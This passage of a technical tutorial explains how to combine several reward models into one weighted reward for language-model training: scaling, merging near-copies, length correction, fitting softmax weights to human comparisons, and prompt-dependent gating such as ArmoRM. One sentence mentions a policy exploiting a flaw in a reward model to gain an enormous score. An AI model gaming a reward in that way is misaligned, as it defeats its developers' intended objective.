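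For weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and spreads of 1 and 10, the new weights are 0.091 and 0.909, and $\beta$ goes from 1 to 5.5. The new weights are the effective weights, scaled to sum to one. The choice of units still affects what "equal weights" means, where a fit starts and how people read the result. If the developer holds $\beta$ at 1, the units also affect which predictions the fit can reach, because weights that sum to one can't all grow to make up for smaller scores.

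Dividing by the standard deviation is the usual default, but it can magnify rare events. Suppose harmlessness is 0 for a safe response and −1 for a dangerous one, and 1% of responses are dangerous. The standard deviation of the differences is about 0.14, so after scaling, a dangerous response loses about seven points, while a typical gap on any other component is one point. The developer may be happy with that penalty, but its size depends on how rare dangerous responses are, not on how serious they are. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) raises the more general objection that scaling each component separately erases their relative sizes, and proposes dividing them all by one common number.

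A standard deviation also depends on which responses are used to measure it. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) combines yes-or-no rubric scores with continuous scores from a reward model. It measures each component's mean and standard deviation on responses from the model before reinforcement learning, then keeps those numbers fixed, because the distributions fluctuate widely early in training.

Paruolo and colleagues describe the 0–1 range as the most common choice for published indices. Rescaling to this range doesn't equalise the spreads. If the dean divides administrative hours by the number of hours in a year, everyone's score falls in a narrow band and administration hardly counts. *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) points out that the method is also sensitive to outliers. For example, one corrupted response with a score of −50 would squeeze all the ordinary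 scores together near 1.

Dividing by the gain of a trained policy takes the most work. The developer trains one policy per component, measures how far each policy raises its own component above the starting model, and divides the component by that gain. A gain of 1 then means the most that training could achieve on that criterion, much as a banana was the top of Ann's scale in the derivation of Harsanyi's theorem. This method works badly when a reward model has an exploitable flaw, because a policy can get an enormous score on it, and dividing by the resulting gain shrinks ordinary differences almost to nothing.

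Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that a learned reward has no natural zero, because the constant that cancels out of Bradley-Terry predictions can differ from prompt to prompt. If the score of a reference response is subtracted, zero means that a response scores the same as the reference. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt and set the reference at the 85th percentile of their scores.

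The reference starts to matter when the developer bends the scores afterwards. Wang and colleagues use

$$u = \log \sigma\big(r - r^{\text{ref}}\big),$$

which is nearly straight well below the reference and flattens out above it. The curve preserves the ranking on each component but changes the ranking by their sum. In their example, one response beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two criteria, and another beats it 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. The raw rewards add up to 4.39 for both responses, a tie. After the transformation the sums are −0.21 and −0.81, so the balanced response wins. The transformed sum is the log of the probability that a response is good enough on every criterion, provided that the judgements are independent.

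Replacing scores with ranks can also change which response wins. In the ibuprofen example, response A won by 1.75 to 1.10. If the better response on each component gets a 1 and the worse one gets a 0, B wins by 0.669 to 0.331 with the same weights. The six-point gap on harmlessness now counts for no more than a two-point gap would. Rescaling scores to the 0–1 range separately for each prompt has the same effect here, because with two candidates the scores can only be 0 and 1.

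### Components that overlap

Two reward models trained on similar data can be nearly identical. Suppose the first two components both measure helpfulness, the third measures harmlessness, and $d = (2, 2, -1)$ for one pair of responses. Weights of (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), (0.55, 0.05, 0.4) and (0, 0.6, 0.4) all give a weighted difference of 0.8 and a 69% chance that people choose the first response. For any pair on which the first two components agree, the prediction depends only on the sum of their weights. If they always agree, no amount of data can determine how that sum is split between them.

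If the second difference is 2.1 instead of 2, the first two sets of weights predict 69.6% and 69.1%. The two sets can now be distinguished from the data in principle, but fits to two slightly different samples could still return very different weights. The weight of 0.05 is therefore not evidence that the second reward model is useless.

Duplicates also bias the initial weighting. If these three components start with equal weights, helpfulness gets two thirds of the total before the weights are fitted to any comparisons. The simplest remedy is to average the near-copies into one component with one logit.

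Weaker correlations also shift influence. Suppose the dean standardises all three scores and weights them equally, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications. The squared correlation with the total is then 0.66 for both teaching and administration, but 0.23 for publications. Paruolo and colleagues examined six real indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. They found that in most cases, because of the correlations, no non-negative weights summing to one could give the components their stated importance. Carlson (2014), in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*, proves that a component's unique contribution to the variance of the total is unambiguously defined only when the components are uncorrelated.

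Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) say in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that whether correlation between rewards needs correcting depends on what the weights are for. If the weights apply to the raw rewards, no correction is needed, since a response that does better on two criteria really has done better on both. They prefer a reading in which a weight of 0.3 on length should not effectively grow just because length tends to move with accuracy. They therefore *whiten* the rewards, replacing them with uncorrelated versions that stay as close as possible to the originals.

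Whitening can turn a weight negative. With two components weighted $a > b > 0$, the lighter one changes sign when the correlation exceeds

$$\frac{2ab}{a^2 + b^2},$$

which is 0.55 for weights of 1.0 and 0.3. In one of their experiments, on mathematics problems, the rewards for accuracy and format had a correlation of about 0.98. Whitening turned the weights into 2.94 and −2.01, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. Protection against reversed signs was one of the reasons to use a softmax in the first place, so merging near-copies looks like the safer fix.

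### Taking length out of a score

A reward model for helpfulness may partly be rewarding length. The standard correction subtracts a multiple of the length $\ell$:

$$r' = r - \lambda \ell, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(d_r, d_\ell)}{\text{Var}(d_\ell)},$$

where $d_r$ and $d_\ell$ are the differences in reward and length between two responses to the same prompt. This value of $\lambda$ leaves the corrected differences uncorrelated with length. For example, if the reward differences have a standard deviation of 1 point, the length differences have one of 100 words, and their correlation is 0.5, then $\lambda$ is 0.005 points per word. An answer that is 200 words longer loses one point. (ArmoRM, a reward model whose weights depend on the prompt, uses a correction of this kind for verbosity.)

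In a weighted sum, this correction is the same as adding length as an extra component with a weight of $-\lambda w_k$. The developer sets this signed weight before the softmax is applied. If brevity is already one of the components, the combined reward penalises length twice. The correction also penalises useful content that makes an answer longer. If the ibuprofen answer is longer because it warns about bleeding, it loses points for the warning.

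Learned rewards can also have biases other than length. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested ODIN, which trains separate reward functions for quality and length, on prompts unlike those in its training data. Quality, as scored by a larger reward model, rose modestly when they used ODIN to pick the best of several responses, but fell when they trained a policy on ODIN's reward.

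### Components that are mostly noise

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, look for unreliable components by how their scores are distributed. They selected ten safety rules, such as one against discrimination, from a pool of 100. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters then rated the responses in about 70,000 pairs on every rule. For each rule they calculated the entropy

$$H_k = -\sum_z p_k(z) \log p_k(z),$$

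where $p_k(z)$ is the share of responses with rating $z$. Entropy is zero when every response gets the same rating and highest when all ratings are equally common. Rules with higher entropy picked the response that people preferred less often. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one source of data, −0.96 on the other and −0.93 on both together, though each figure rests on only ten rules.

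Their method turns entropy directly into weights:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/2}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/2}}.$$

This is a softmax with logits of $-H_k/2$, and it involves no fitting. A rule whose entropy is one unit higher than another's gets about 61% of the other's weight. On the safety part of RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better, these weights reached 88.5% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a network that chose weights for each prompt. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, Do Not Answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. No other task moved by more than two points. With a different starting model, overall accuracy rose more, from 77.7% to 83.1%.

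Entropy is a doubtful measure of reliability in general. A rule that gives every response the same score has zero entropy and so gets the largest weight, although it never affects a comparison, while a rule whose scores spread evenly and follow people's choices perfectly would get the smallest. Part of the gain may also come from correcting for differences in spread. On a common 0–1 scale, high-entropy scores tend to be more spread out, so they have more influence under equal weights, and the entropy weights partly cancel this. No baseline tested this explanation by dividing the scores by their spread.

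Li and colleagues also prove that if a rule doesn't separate better responses from worse ones and its weight starts near zero, the weight will stay near zero. But a softmax over ten components with equal logits starts each weight at 0.1. A developer who has preference labels can measure each rule's accuracy directly, so entropy is most useful where there are no labels.

A developer can try to improve a weak component instead of giving it less weight. Models that give separate scores for attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity are often weak, because good attribute ratings are expensive to collect. Zhang and colleagues trained one such model and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model separately, then combined the two models' scores. When they used the combination to pick the best of many responses, it did worse than the Bradley-Terry model alone.

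They then trained both on a shared network with two outputs, one learning from chosen and rejected responses and the other from attribute ratings. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, 40,000 preference pairs and 20,000 rated responses, the average of the attribute scores rose from 66.0% to 79.9% on RewardBench. With a smaller Gemma model, the Bradley-Terry output rose from 64.2% to 71.0%. On larger datasets, Mistral's attribute scores improved from 76.3% to 80.7% overall but dropped from 65.1% to 61.0% on the hard chat questions. These tests averaged the attributes equally, so they are evidence of how good the components are, but not of how to weight them.

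### Checks before fitting

A developer can run most of these checks on the reward differences in the pairs that they plan to use for the fit.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation of each component's differences | One is many times larger than another, so equal weights won't mean equal influence |
| The largest differences | A few lie ten or more standard deviations out, which suggests a parsing error |
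| Share of pairs with a difference of zero | Nearly all of them, so the fit has little evidence about that weight |
| Share of the remaining pairs in which the component favours the response people chose | Near 50% suggests noise; well below 50% suggests a reversed sign, which a softmax would hide |
| Correlations between components | Above about 0.9, which suggests near-copies to merge |
| Correlation with the difference in length | Strong, so the component may partly be measuring length |
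| The same standard deviations on another model's responses | Very different, so the scale may not hold as the policy changes |

A component can score near 50% on the fourth check and still belong in the reward. If only one pair in fifty involves any danger, small random differences in the harmlessness score on the other 49 will mostly determine its result. The developer should repeat the check on the dangerous pairs alone.

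## Fitting the weights through a softmax

Fitting the weights takes little computation once the component reward functions are fixed and on comparable scales. The data are comparisons in which a person chose one response over another. For each comparison, $d$ lists each component's reward for the chosen response minus its reward for the rejected one, and $w \cdot d = \sum_k w_k d_k$ is the resulting difference in weighted reward.

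1. Score both responses in every comparison on all $K$ components and store the differences. The components are fixed, so this happens only once.
2. Set every logit to 0, which makes the weights equal, and set the scale factor $\beta$ to 1.
3. Compute the weights from the logits. Then compute $P = \sigma(\beta\, w \cdot d)$ for each comparison, the probability that the model gives to the choice the person made.
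4. Average the loss, $-\ln P$, over all the comparisons.
5. Move the logits, and usually $\beta$ as well, a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the loss stops falling, then measure the loss on comparisons kept out of the fit.

A model that gives every observed choice a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. The loss is 0.01 at a probability of 99% and 4.6 at 1%, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many good predictions.

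The weights have to be fitted to people's choices, not to the weighted reward itself. *You Only Train Once* (Sakaridis, 2025) uses a softmax to learn weights for the several losses that train a vision network, and adjusts those weights to lower the same total loss. The gradient then moves weight towards whichever loss is already below the average, so a penalty is needed to limit this shift. Similarly, adjusting reward weights to raise the policy's own score would move weight towards whichever component gives the highest scores.

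### The gradient

The gradient gives the effect of a small change in each logit on the loss. It comes from the chain rule in two parts. For the logistic function, the derivative of $-\ln \sigma(z)$ is $-(1-\sigma(z))$, so

$$\frac{\partial(-\ln P)}{\partial (w\cdot d)} = -\beta(1-P).$$

Raising one logit raises its own weight and lowers all the others:

$$\frac{\partial w_k}{\partial \theta_k} = w_k(1-w_k), \qquad \frac{\partial w_j}{\partial \theta_k} = -w_j w_k \quad (j \neq k).$$

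Multiplying each of these changes by the matching difference and adding them up gives the effect on the weighted lead:

$$\frac{\partial (w \cdot d)}{\partial \theta_k} = w_k d_k - w_k \sum_j w_j d_j = w_k\,(d_k - w\cdot d).$$

The product of the two parts is the gradient for one comparison:

$$\frac{\partial(-\ln P)}{\partial \theta_k} = -\beta\,(1-P)\,w_k\,(d_k - w \cdot d).$$

Gradient descent moves each logit in the opposite direction to its gradient, so the minus sign disappears in the update. The size of the move depends on four factors:

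- $\beta$ sets how strongly a change in the weighted reward affects the prediction.
- $1-P$ is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person didn't make. A comparison that the model already predicts at 99% has almost no effect. A mislabelled one that it predicts at 1% has nearly the largest effect possible, which is why it is worth looking for labelling errors before the fit.
- $w_k$ is the component's current weight. Components with little weight move slowly.
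- $d_k - w \cdot d$ is the chosen response's lead on this component minus its average lead. The sign of this factor decides whether the logit goes up or down.

Because of the last factor, a component can score the person's chosen response higher than the other and still lose weight. If $d = (2, 0.3, 1)$ and the weights are equal, the average lead is 1.1. The second component's lead is only 0.3, so its logit falls, whereas in ordinary logistic regression its coefficient would rise.

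Over a whole dataset, the fit adds up these moves and stops when they cancel. At that point, every component with weight left has the same average lead, counting each comparison in proportion to its $1-P$. Shifting weight between components would then no longer help with the choices to which the model assigns low probability.

### One step in full

For three components with equal weights, $\beta = 1$, and one comparison with $d = (2, -1, 0.5)$, the weighted lead is $(2 - 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5$. This gives $P = \sigma(0.5) = 0.622$ and $1 - P = 0.378$. With a step size of 1, each logit changes by $0.378 \times 0.333 \times (d_k - 0.5)$.

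| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference $d_k$ | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Weight before | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| $d_k - w \cdot d$ | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Change in logit | +0.189 | −0.189 | 0 |
| Weight after | 0.398 | 0.273 | 0.329 |

The weighted lead is now 0.688 and $P$ has risen to 0.665. The third component's logit didn't move because its difference was exactly average. Its weight still fell slightly because the exponential of the first logit rose by more than the exponential of the second fell, so the total in the denominator grew.

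Two more steps on the same comparison raise the first weight to 0.517. If this were the only comparison, the weights would keep moving towards (1, 0, 0), where $P$ is 0.881. In a real dataset, other comparisons move the weights in the opposite direction, and the weights usually settle before any of them reaches 1.

### The scale factor

The weighted lead is an average of the component differences, so

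$$P \le \sigma\big(\beta \max_k d_k\big).$$

This causes the 73% cap in the 60/40 example. When people choose more consistently than the cap allows, the fit distorts the weights to make up for the missing confidence.

For example, suppose that three components have independent differences that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that people choose according to weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with $\beta = 4$. With unlimited data, fits with $\beta$ held at different values would return these weights:

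| $\beta$ held at | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.845 | 0.155 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.556 | 0.306 | 0.138 |

When $\beta$ is too low, the fit concentrates the weight on the strongest component, because averaging over several components shrinks the weighted lead. The third component drops out of the fitted reward, although people care about it, and the reward misorders about one pair in ten. Setting $\beta$ too high does much less damage here. It spreads the weights out a little, which makes overconfident predictions less extreme.

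The simplest solution is to fit $\beta$ together with the logits. Storing $\ln \beta$ keeps $\beta$ positive, and the gradient of the loss with respect to $\ln \beta$ is $-\beta(1-P)\,(w \cdot d)$. So $\beta$ rises after a comparison if the chosen response had the higher weighted reward, and falls if the other response did.

Travel-choice researchers have long dealt with the same scale parameter. Bierlaire, in *Note on the scale parameter*, points out that when both the scale and the coefficients are free, the data determine only their products, so doubling the scale and halving every coefficient leaves the predictions unchanged. Researchers in that field usually set the scale to 1. EPFL's *Moneymetric and heteroscedastic specification* instead fixes the coefficient on cost at −1, so that utility is measured in Swiss francs. Requiring the weights to sum to one is another such convention,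 but it works only if the scale is then free to vary. Also holding $\beta$ at 1 adds a restriction that may not fit the data.

The restriction does no harm in some other kinds of reward learning. In *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, Qu, He and colleagues (2023) infer rewards from demonstrations by an expert who acts optimally. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, so any positive multiple of the right weights fits equally well. A reward of zero everywhere also fits equally well. Their simplex constraint rules out zero and picks one of the multiples. Comparisons are different because people choose inconsistently, and how inconsistent they are is evidence about the scale.

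*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) fits the scale along with the weights, starting from 100, which would suit scores that differ by hundredths of a point. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses simplex weights with no scale factor, but it trains the components together with the weights, so the components can grow or shrink to the right scale. When it later fits weights for a new person, it keeps the components fixed, so the cap limits how well it can fit someone who chooses much more consistently than the people it was trained on.

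Pooling comparisons from different people makes $\beta$ harder to interpret. Hess and Train (2017) describe people whose coefficients are all larger than other people's because factors outside the model affect their choices less. They stress that the data can't separate this difference in scale from other differences between people. Suppose two annotators have the same weights, but one chooses with $\beta = 4$ and the other with $\beta = 0.5$. On pairs with a weighted lead of one point, their pooled choices look like those of a single annotator with $\beta = 1.4$. With a lead of a quarter of a point, the apparent $\beta$ is 2.1. If the two annotators also have different priorities, the pooled weights will tend to be closer to the more consistent annotator's.

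### The same model as a logistic regression

Multiply each weight by the scale factor and call the result $v_k = \beta w_k$. The loss for one comparison becomes

$$-\ln P = \ln\big(1 + e^{-v \cdot d}\big), \qquad v_k \ge 0.$$

This is logistic regression on the component differences, with no intercept and no negative coefficients. Any such coefficients convert back into a scale factor and weights, provided that they aren't all zero:

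$$\beta = \sum_k v_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{v_k}{\sum_j v_j}.$$

For instance, coefficients of 2.4, 1.2 and 0.4 correspond to $\beta = 4$ and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. So fitting $\beta$ and softmax weights together is equivalent to fitting the coefficients directly, except that a coefficient can be exactly zero, while a softmax weight can only approach zero.

The regression is *convex* in its coefficients, meaning that the loss never rises above the straight line segment between any two of its points. Every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global one, so a method that keeps going downhill will reach the lowest value if there is one. The loss isn't convex in the logits. With two components, $d = (1, -1)$ and $\beta = 1$, it falls from 1.31 to 0.31 as the first logit rises from far below the second to far above it, and it flattens out at both ends. The loss stays between these two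 limits for all values of the logits, which a convex function can do only if it is constant.

Gradient descent on the logits can't get stuck at a suboptimal local minimum. When the gradient is zero at some finite set of logits, the loss has the same partial derivative with respect to every weight, so moving a little weight from one component to another doesn't change the loss to first order. Because the loss is convex in the weights, these weights minimize it. The same argument holds when $\beta$ is fitted too. Gradient descent can still spend a very long time on a plateau near a corner or an edge of the simplex.

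Sakaridis found something different when the weights and the network changed together. He trained five networks from different starting weights, and they ended at two different solutions, one of which gave almost no weight to one of the losses. Each solution did better on one of the two test sets. When the components are fixed, if two runs end with different loss values, at least one of them stopped too early.

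The regression also gives a direct check on the fit:

1. Fit the coefficients with an optimiser that accepts lower bounds, such as L-BFGS-B. Turn off any default penalty and the intercept.
2. Add up the coefficients to get $\beta$, and divide by the sum to get the weights.
3. Compare the average loss with that of the softmax fit. Without a penalty on the logits, the two should agree to three or four decimal places.
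4. Fit again without the lower bounds. If every coefficient is positive, the result will be the same. A clearly negative coefficient points to a component that the softmax fit has pushed towards zero, and the developer should find out why.

Most standard software requires both outcomes in the data, but here every comparison is recorded as a win for the chosen response. Reversing the sign of $d$ in a random half of the comparisons and labelling those as losses solves this without changing the model.

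The regression is better for fitting one set of weights to fixed components, because it is faster and has no plateaus. The softmax is more useful when the weights are part of something larger, such as a network that produces different weights for each prompt.

### How the softmax affects learning

The gradients for one comparison always sum to zero, so plain gradient descent keeps the average logit where it started. Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each logit separately, can shift all the logits together, which is harmless because only their differences affect the weights. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) lists this redundant degree of freedom among the drawbacks of the softmax. Sakaridis removes it by fixing one logit at 0, which doesn't change the best weights.

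More importantly, the factor $w_k$ makes a component's logit change slowly when its weight is small. Suppose the weights in the worked step, where $d = (2, -1, 0.5)$, start at 0.01, 0.495 and 0.495. The first component explains the choice best, but its logit rises by only 0.012, compared with 0.189 when the weights were equal. The third component's logit rises by 0.200, and the first component's weight falls from 0.0100 to 0.00997.

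*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) shows how long this can last. Its example is a policy that uses a softmax to choose among three actions with fixed rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The gradient is $w_k(r_k - w \cdot r)$, where the weights $w$ are the action probabilities. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy almost always took the best action after 100 steps. With the first two probabilities swapped, it moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 steps to move away from it. The cause of the delay carries over to a fit of reward weights, but the numbers don't, because the objective here is linear and its best point is always at a corner unless there is a tie.

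The same factor makes it slow to remove a useless component. As the component's weight shrinks, its updates shrink too, so the weight eventually becomes roughly proportional to one over the number of steps. Getting from 0.01 to 0.001 takes about ten times as long as getting from 0.1 to 0.01. If the regression sets a coefficient to exactly zero, it is simpler to delete the component and refit.

Having many components also slows the start. *Improving fine-grained understanding in image-text pre-training* (2024) finds that when softmax weights over image patches are nearly uniform, the gradient shrinks with the square of the number of patches. The reward weights behave similarly. With $K$ equal weights, each logit's step includes a factor of $1/K$, and converting the change in the logit to a change in the weight adds another. Going from 5 components to 50 therefore makes the first changes in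 the weights about a hundred times smaller at the same step size. The paper also describes softmax as a winner-takes-all process, using an example that applies softmax repeatedly to its own output. When reward weights are fitted, however, the loss pulls them back if one gets too large.

### Starting point and step size

Starting with equal logits is safest. Mei and colleagues prove that, in their problem, the probability of the best action rises at every step from this start. A developer with a strong prior view can start elsewhere, but shouldn't give any component an initial weight below about 0.05. Fitting $\beta$ alone, with the weights held equal, gives a good initial value for $\beta$.

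With fixed components, the stored differences form a table with one row per comparison and $K$ columns. Even 100,000 comparisons fit easily in memory, so every step can use all of them, and the noise from small batches goes away. Bose and colleagues used Adam with a step size of 0.1 when they fitted weights for new people. At that setting, a logit typically moves by about 0.1 or less per step, so the ratio between two weights changes by at most about 22%. Adam also divides each step by the recent size of that logit's gradient, which largely cancels the factor $w_k$ and helps small weights recover. (Multiplicative updates, another way to fit weights on the simplex, don't have this factor at all.)

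Plain gradient descent needs more care, because a good step size depends on the spread of the differences, the number of components and $\beta$. If the loss goes up and down from step to step, the step is too large.

### Penalties and temperature

With few comparisons, the best-fitting weights may lie near a corner by chance. A penalty that favours equal weights reduces this risk. The two common choices are

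$$\tau \sum_k w_k \ln w_k \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_k \theta_k^2.$$

The first rewards weights with high entropy. The second keeps the logits close to zero, and also stops them from drifting together.

The entropy and squared penalties behave differently near a corner. At weights of 0.01, 0.495 and 0.495, the entropy penalty raises the small component's logit at a rate of only $0.04\tau$, because its gradient contains the factor $w_k$ too. The squared penalty raises it at a rate of $2.6\lambda$ if the logits average zero. An entropy penalty can therefore keep weights away from a corner but brings them back slowly, so the squared penalty is the better default. Sakaridis used entropy with an extra term that stops the logits from growing without limit.

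Both penalties bias the answer. Mei and colleagues prove that an entropy penalty makes their problem converge much faster, but to a different point. With their rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and $\tau = 0.1$, the best probabilities become 0.73, 0.27 and almost zero, instead of 1, 0 and 0. They suggest using the penalty to get near the solution and then turning it off, or reducing it gradually. For reward weights, the penalty also helps prevent fitting to chance patterns in the comparisons, and the developer can choose the strength that gives the lowest loss on held-out comparisons. When the loss is an average, dividing the penalty by the number of comparisons reduces its influence as more comparisons are added.

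The exact strength of the penalty may not matter much. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) used softmax weights and a learned scale to combine the layers of a language network. They compared a strong squared penalty, which kept the combination close to an average of the layers, with one a thousand times weaker. The weaker penalty did better by 0.2 points on each of three language tasks.

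Some implementations divide the logits by a *temperature* before the softmax. When the logits are learned, the temperature adds nothing to the model, because the logits can grow or shrink to compensate. In plain gradient descent, it only changes the speed of learning, so a temperature of 2 has the same effect as dividing the step size by four. Changing the temperature after the fit is worse, because the weights then no longer match people's choices. If the predictions are too confident or not confident enough, $\beta$ is the parameter to change.

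### How many comparisons are enough

The answer depends on whether the developer wants to rank responses or to report the weights. For the weights, a standard calculation gives their uncertainty. With three uncorrelated components scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and true weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the standard error of the largest weight is approximately:

| Comparisons | People choose with $\beta = 1$ | People choose with $\beta = 4$ |
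|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.007 |

With 100 comparisons from inconsistent people, a true weight of 0.6 could easily come out as 0.4 or 0.8. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. Qu and colleagues derive the same rate for demonstrations, and their error bound also grows with the number of features. Weights are harder to separate when components overlap, and two components with a correlation of 0.9 need roughly five times as many comparisons as two uncorrelated ones.

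Ranking takes much less data. Bose and colleagues fitted weights for people who had not contributed to training the components, then tested how often the weighted reward was highest for the response each person preferred.

| Dataset | Comparisons per new person | Accuracy with own weights | Accuracy with one shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | 9 | 93.3% | 86.4% |
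| Reddit summaries | 50 | 66.7% | 64.3% |
| PRISM | about 4 | 71.0% | 61.0% |

The other two datasets contain choices by real people, but PersonalLLM simulates them with a noiseless weighted sum of ten reward models, which is close to the best case for this method. Four comparisons can't determine several weights with any precision, so much of the gain on PRISM probably comes from having good components. Rankings can also be mostly correct even when the weights are far off. In the earlier example with $\beta$ held at 1, the fit lost a component altogether and still ordered nine pairs in ten correctly.

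A developer who plans to publish the weights, or to let people debate them, should therefore report how uncertain the weights are. One way to estimate this is to resample the prompts with replacement, refit the weights, and repeat a few hundred times. Resampling prompts rather than individual comparisons keeps comparisons that share a prompt together, and the developer should split off the held-out set by prompt for the same reason.

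### Signs of a bad fit

| Sign | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| The loss is clearly higher than that of the non-negative regression | The run stopped on a plateau, $\beta$ is fixed at a poor value, or the penalty is strong |
| The held-out loss is above 0.69, worse than even odds | Some differences have the wrong sign, or the fit is overconfident after too few comparisons |
| $\beta$ keeps rising | Some set of weights ranks every training pair correctly, so more confidence always lowers the loss |
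| $\beta$ falls close to zero | The components don't explain the choices, or many labels are wrong |
| One weight is close to 1 | $\beta$ is too low, or the other components really add little |
| Two runs end with different weights but the same loss | Two components are near-copies |
| A weight is near zero, but its component usually agrees with people's choices | Another component already supplies the same information, or the weight is stuck near an edge |
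| The model gives its favoured response 90%, but people choose it 70% of the time | The fit has too few comparisons, or it pools people who differ in consistency or priorities |

With small datasets, $\beta$ often rises steadily, which is easy to mistake for success because accuracy on the training comparisons is perfect. Bierlaire notes that as the scale goes to infinity, the model becomes deterministic, giving the better-scoring option a probability of 1. Adding a mild penalty on $\ln \beta$ or choosing $\beta$ on held-out comparisons prevents this.

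To check for the last sign in the table, the developer groups held-out pairs by how confident the model is in the response it ranks higher, then counts how often people chose that response in each group. If the model is overconfident by a similar amount throughout, a smaller $\beta$ will fix this without changing the weights. If it is overconfident on some kinds of prompt and underconfident on others, no single $\beta$ can correct both, and one set of weights may not be enough either.

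## One set of weights for everyone, one per person or one per prompt

A single set of weights trades off the reward functions at the same rates for every prompt and every user. A developer can instead let the prompt determine the weights, or fit separate weights for each person. All three designs compute the weights with a softmax but differ in where the logits come from.

| Design | Logits | Numbers to fit with 10 components | When to consider it |
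|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | One list, $\theta_k$ | 9, plus $\beta$ | People mostly agree, or nobody recorded who made which choice |
| Per prompt | A network computes $\theta_k(x)$ from the prompt | Often millions | The importance of a component changes with the subject |
| Per person | One list for each user, $\theta_{u,k}$ | 9 per person | The same people answer many comparisons and disagree in consistent ways |

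Shared weights are the default because they need the least data. With little extra work, the developer can test whether they are enough by sorting the comparisons by topic, fitting weights to each topic separately, and checking whether the loss on held-out comparisons falls. The developer can do the same for individual people if some of them have each answered a few hundred comparisons.

A softmax also makes the designs easy to combine, because the developer can add a person's logits to the prompt's. If a person's brevity logit is 1.1 above average, brevity gets about three times its usual weight relative to the other components, whatever the prompt. However, one person's logits could push the weight on harmlessness close to zero, which may hurt somebody else. To prevent this, the developer can reserve, say, 30% of the weight for harmlessness and let the softmax divide the other 70%.

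### Weights that depend on the prompt

Researchers call a network that computes weights from the prompt a *gating network*. Here are some invented logits for helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity, in that order:

| Prompt | Logits | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Any prompt, with shared weights | 1.0, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.547, 0.331, 0.122 |
| How much ibuprofen is safe on a blood thinner? | 1.0, 2.5, −0.5 | 0.175, 0.786, 0.039 |
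| How many millilitres are in three cups? | 1.0, −2.0, 0.5 | 0.604, 0.030, 0.366 |

For the ibuprofen question, the predicted chance that a person prefers the careful response rises from 66% to 99%. For the conversion, harmlessness gets almost no weight, and differences in harmlessness between two answers would mostly be noise.

ArmoRM, which Wang and colleagues released in 2024, works this way. They trained it in stages:

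1. They took a frozen language model with 8 billion parameters and trained 19 component reward functions on top of it. Each component predicts people's or models' ratings of one attribute, such as correctness or verbosity.
2. They corrected the components for length by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score.
3. They froze the components and trained the gating network on ten datasets of comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss with a scale factor that started at 100.

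The gating network has about six million adjustable parameters, whereas one shared set of weights over 19 components has 18. The gating network computes the weights from the prompt alone. If the weights also depended on the response, two answers to the same question could get different weights, and an answer could score well because less weight fell on the component where it does badly.

The length correction was necessary because most of the other components were highly correlated with verbosity and softmax weights can't be negative, so any choice of weights would have rewarded length. A signed regression could have offset this by giving the verbosity component a negative weight. The correction is the same for every prompt, although someone who asks for a detailed explanation presumably wants a longer answer than someone who asks for a phone number.

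On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model of the same size that supplied its frozen network. The largest gains were on hard chat questions (65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (86.4 to 97.3), while the score on ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. It is unclear how much the gating contributed, because ArmoRM also learned from detailed ratings and the published comparison does not include the same 19 components with fixed weights. The safety tests in *ENCORE* did include such a comparison, in which a network that chose weights for each prompt beat equal weights by only half a point.

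Three months after ArmoRM, Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, kept the gating but had each component predict a distribution of ratings instead of a single number. At the same size, this model scored 91.2 on RewardBench's four main categories, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM. The small gain came from changing the components, so it is little evidence for or against the gating. The best model in Dorka's comparison scored 92.2 and came from a line of work that combines attribute scores with fixed weights, though it had 340 billion parameters.

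### When separate weights for each person pay off

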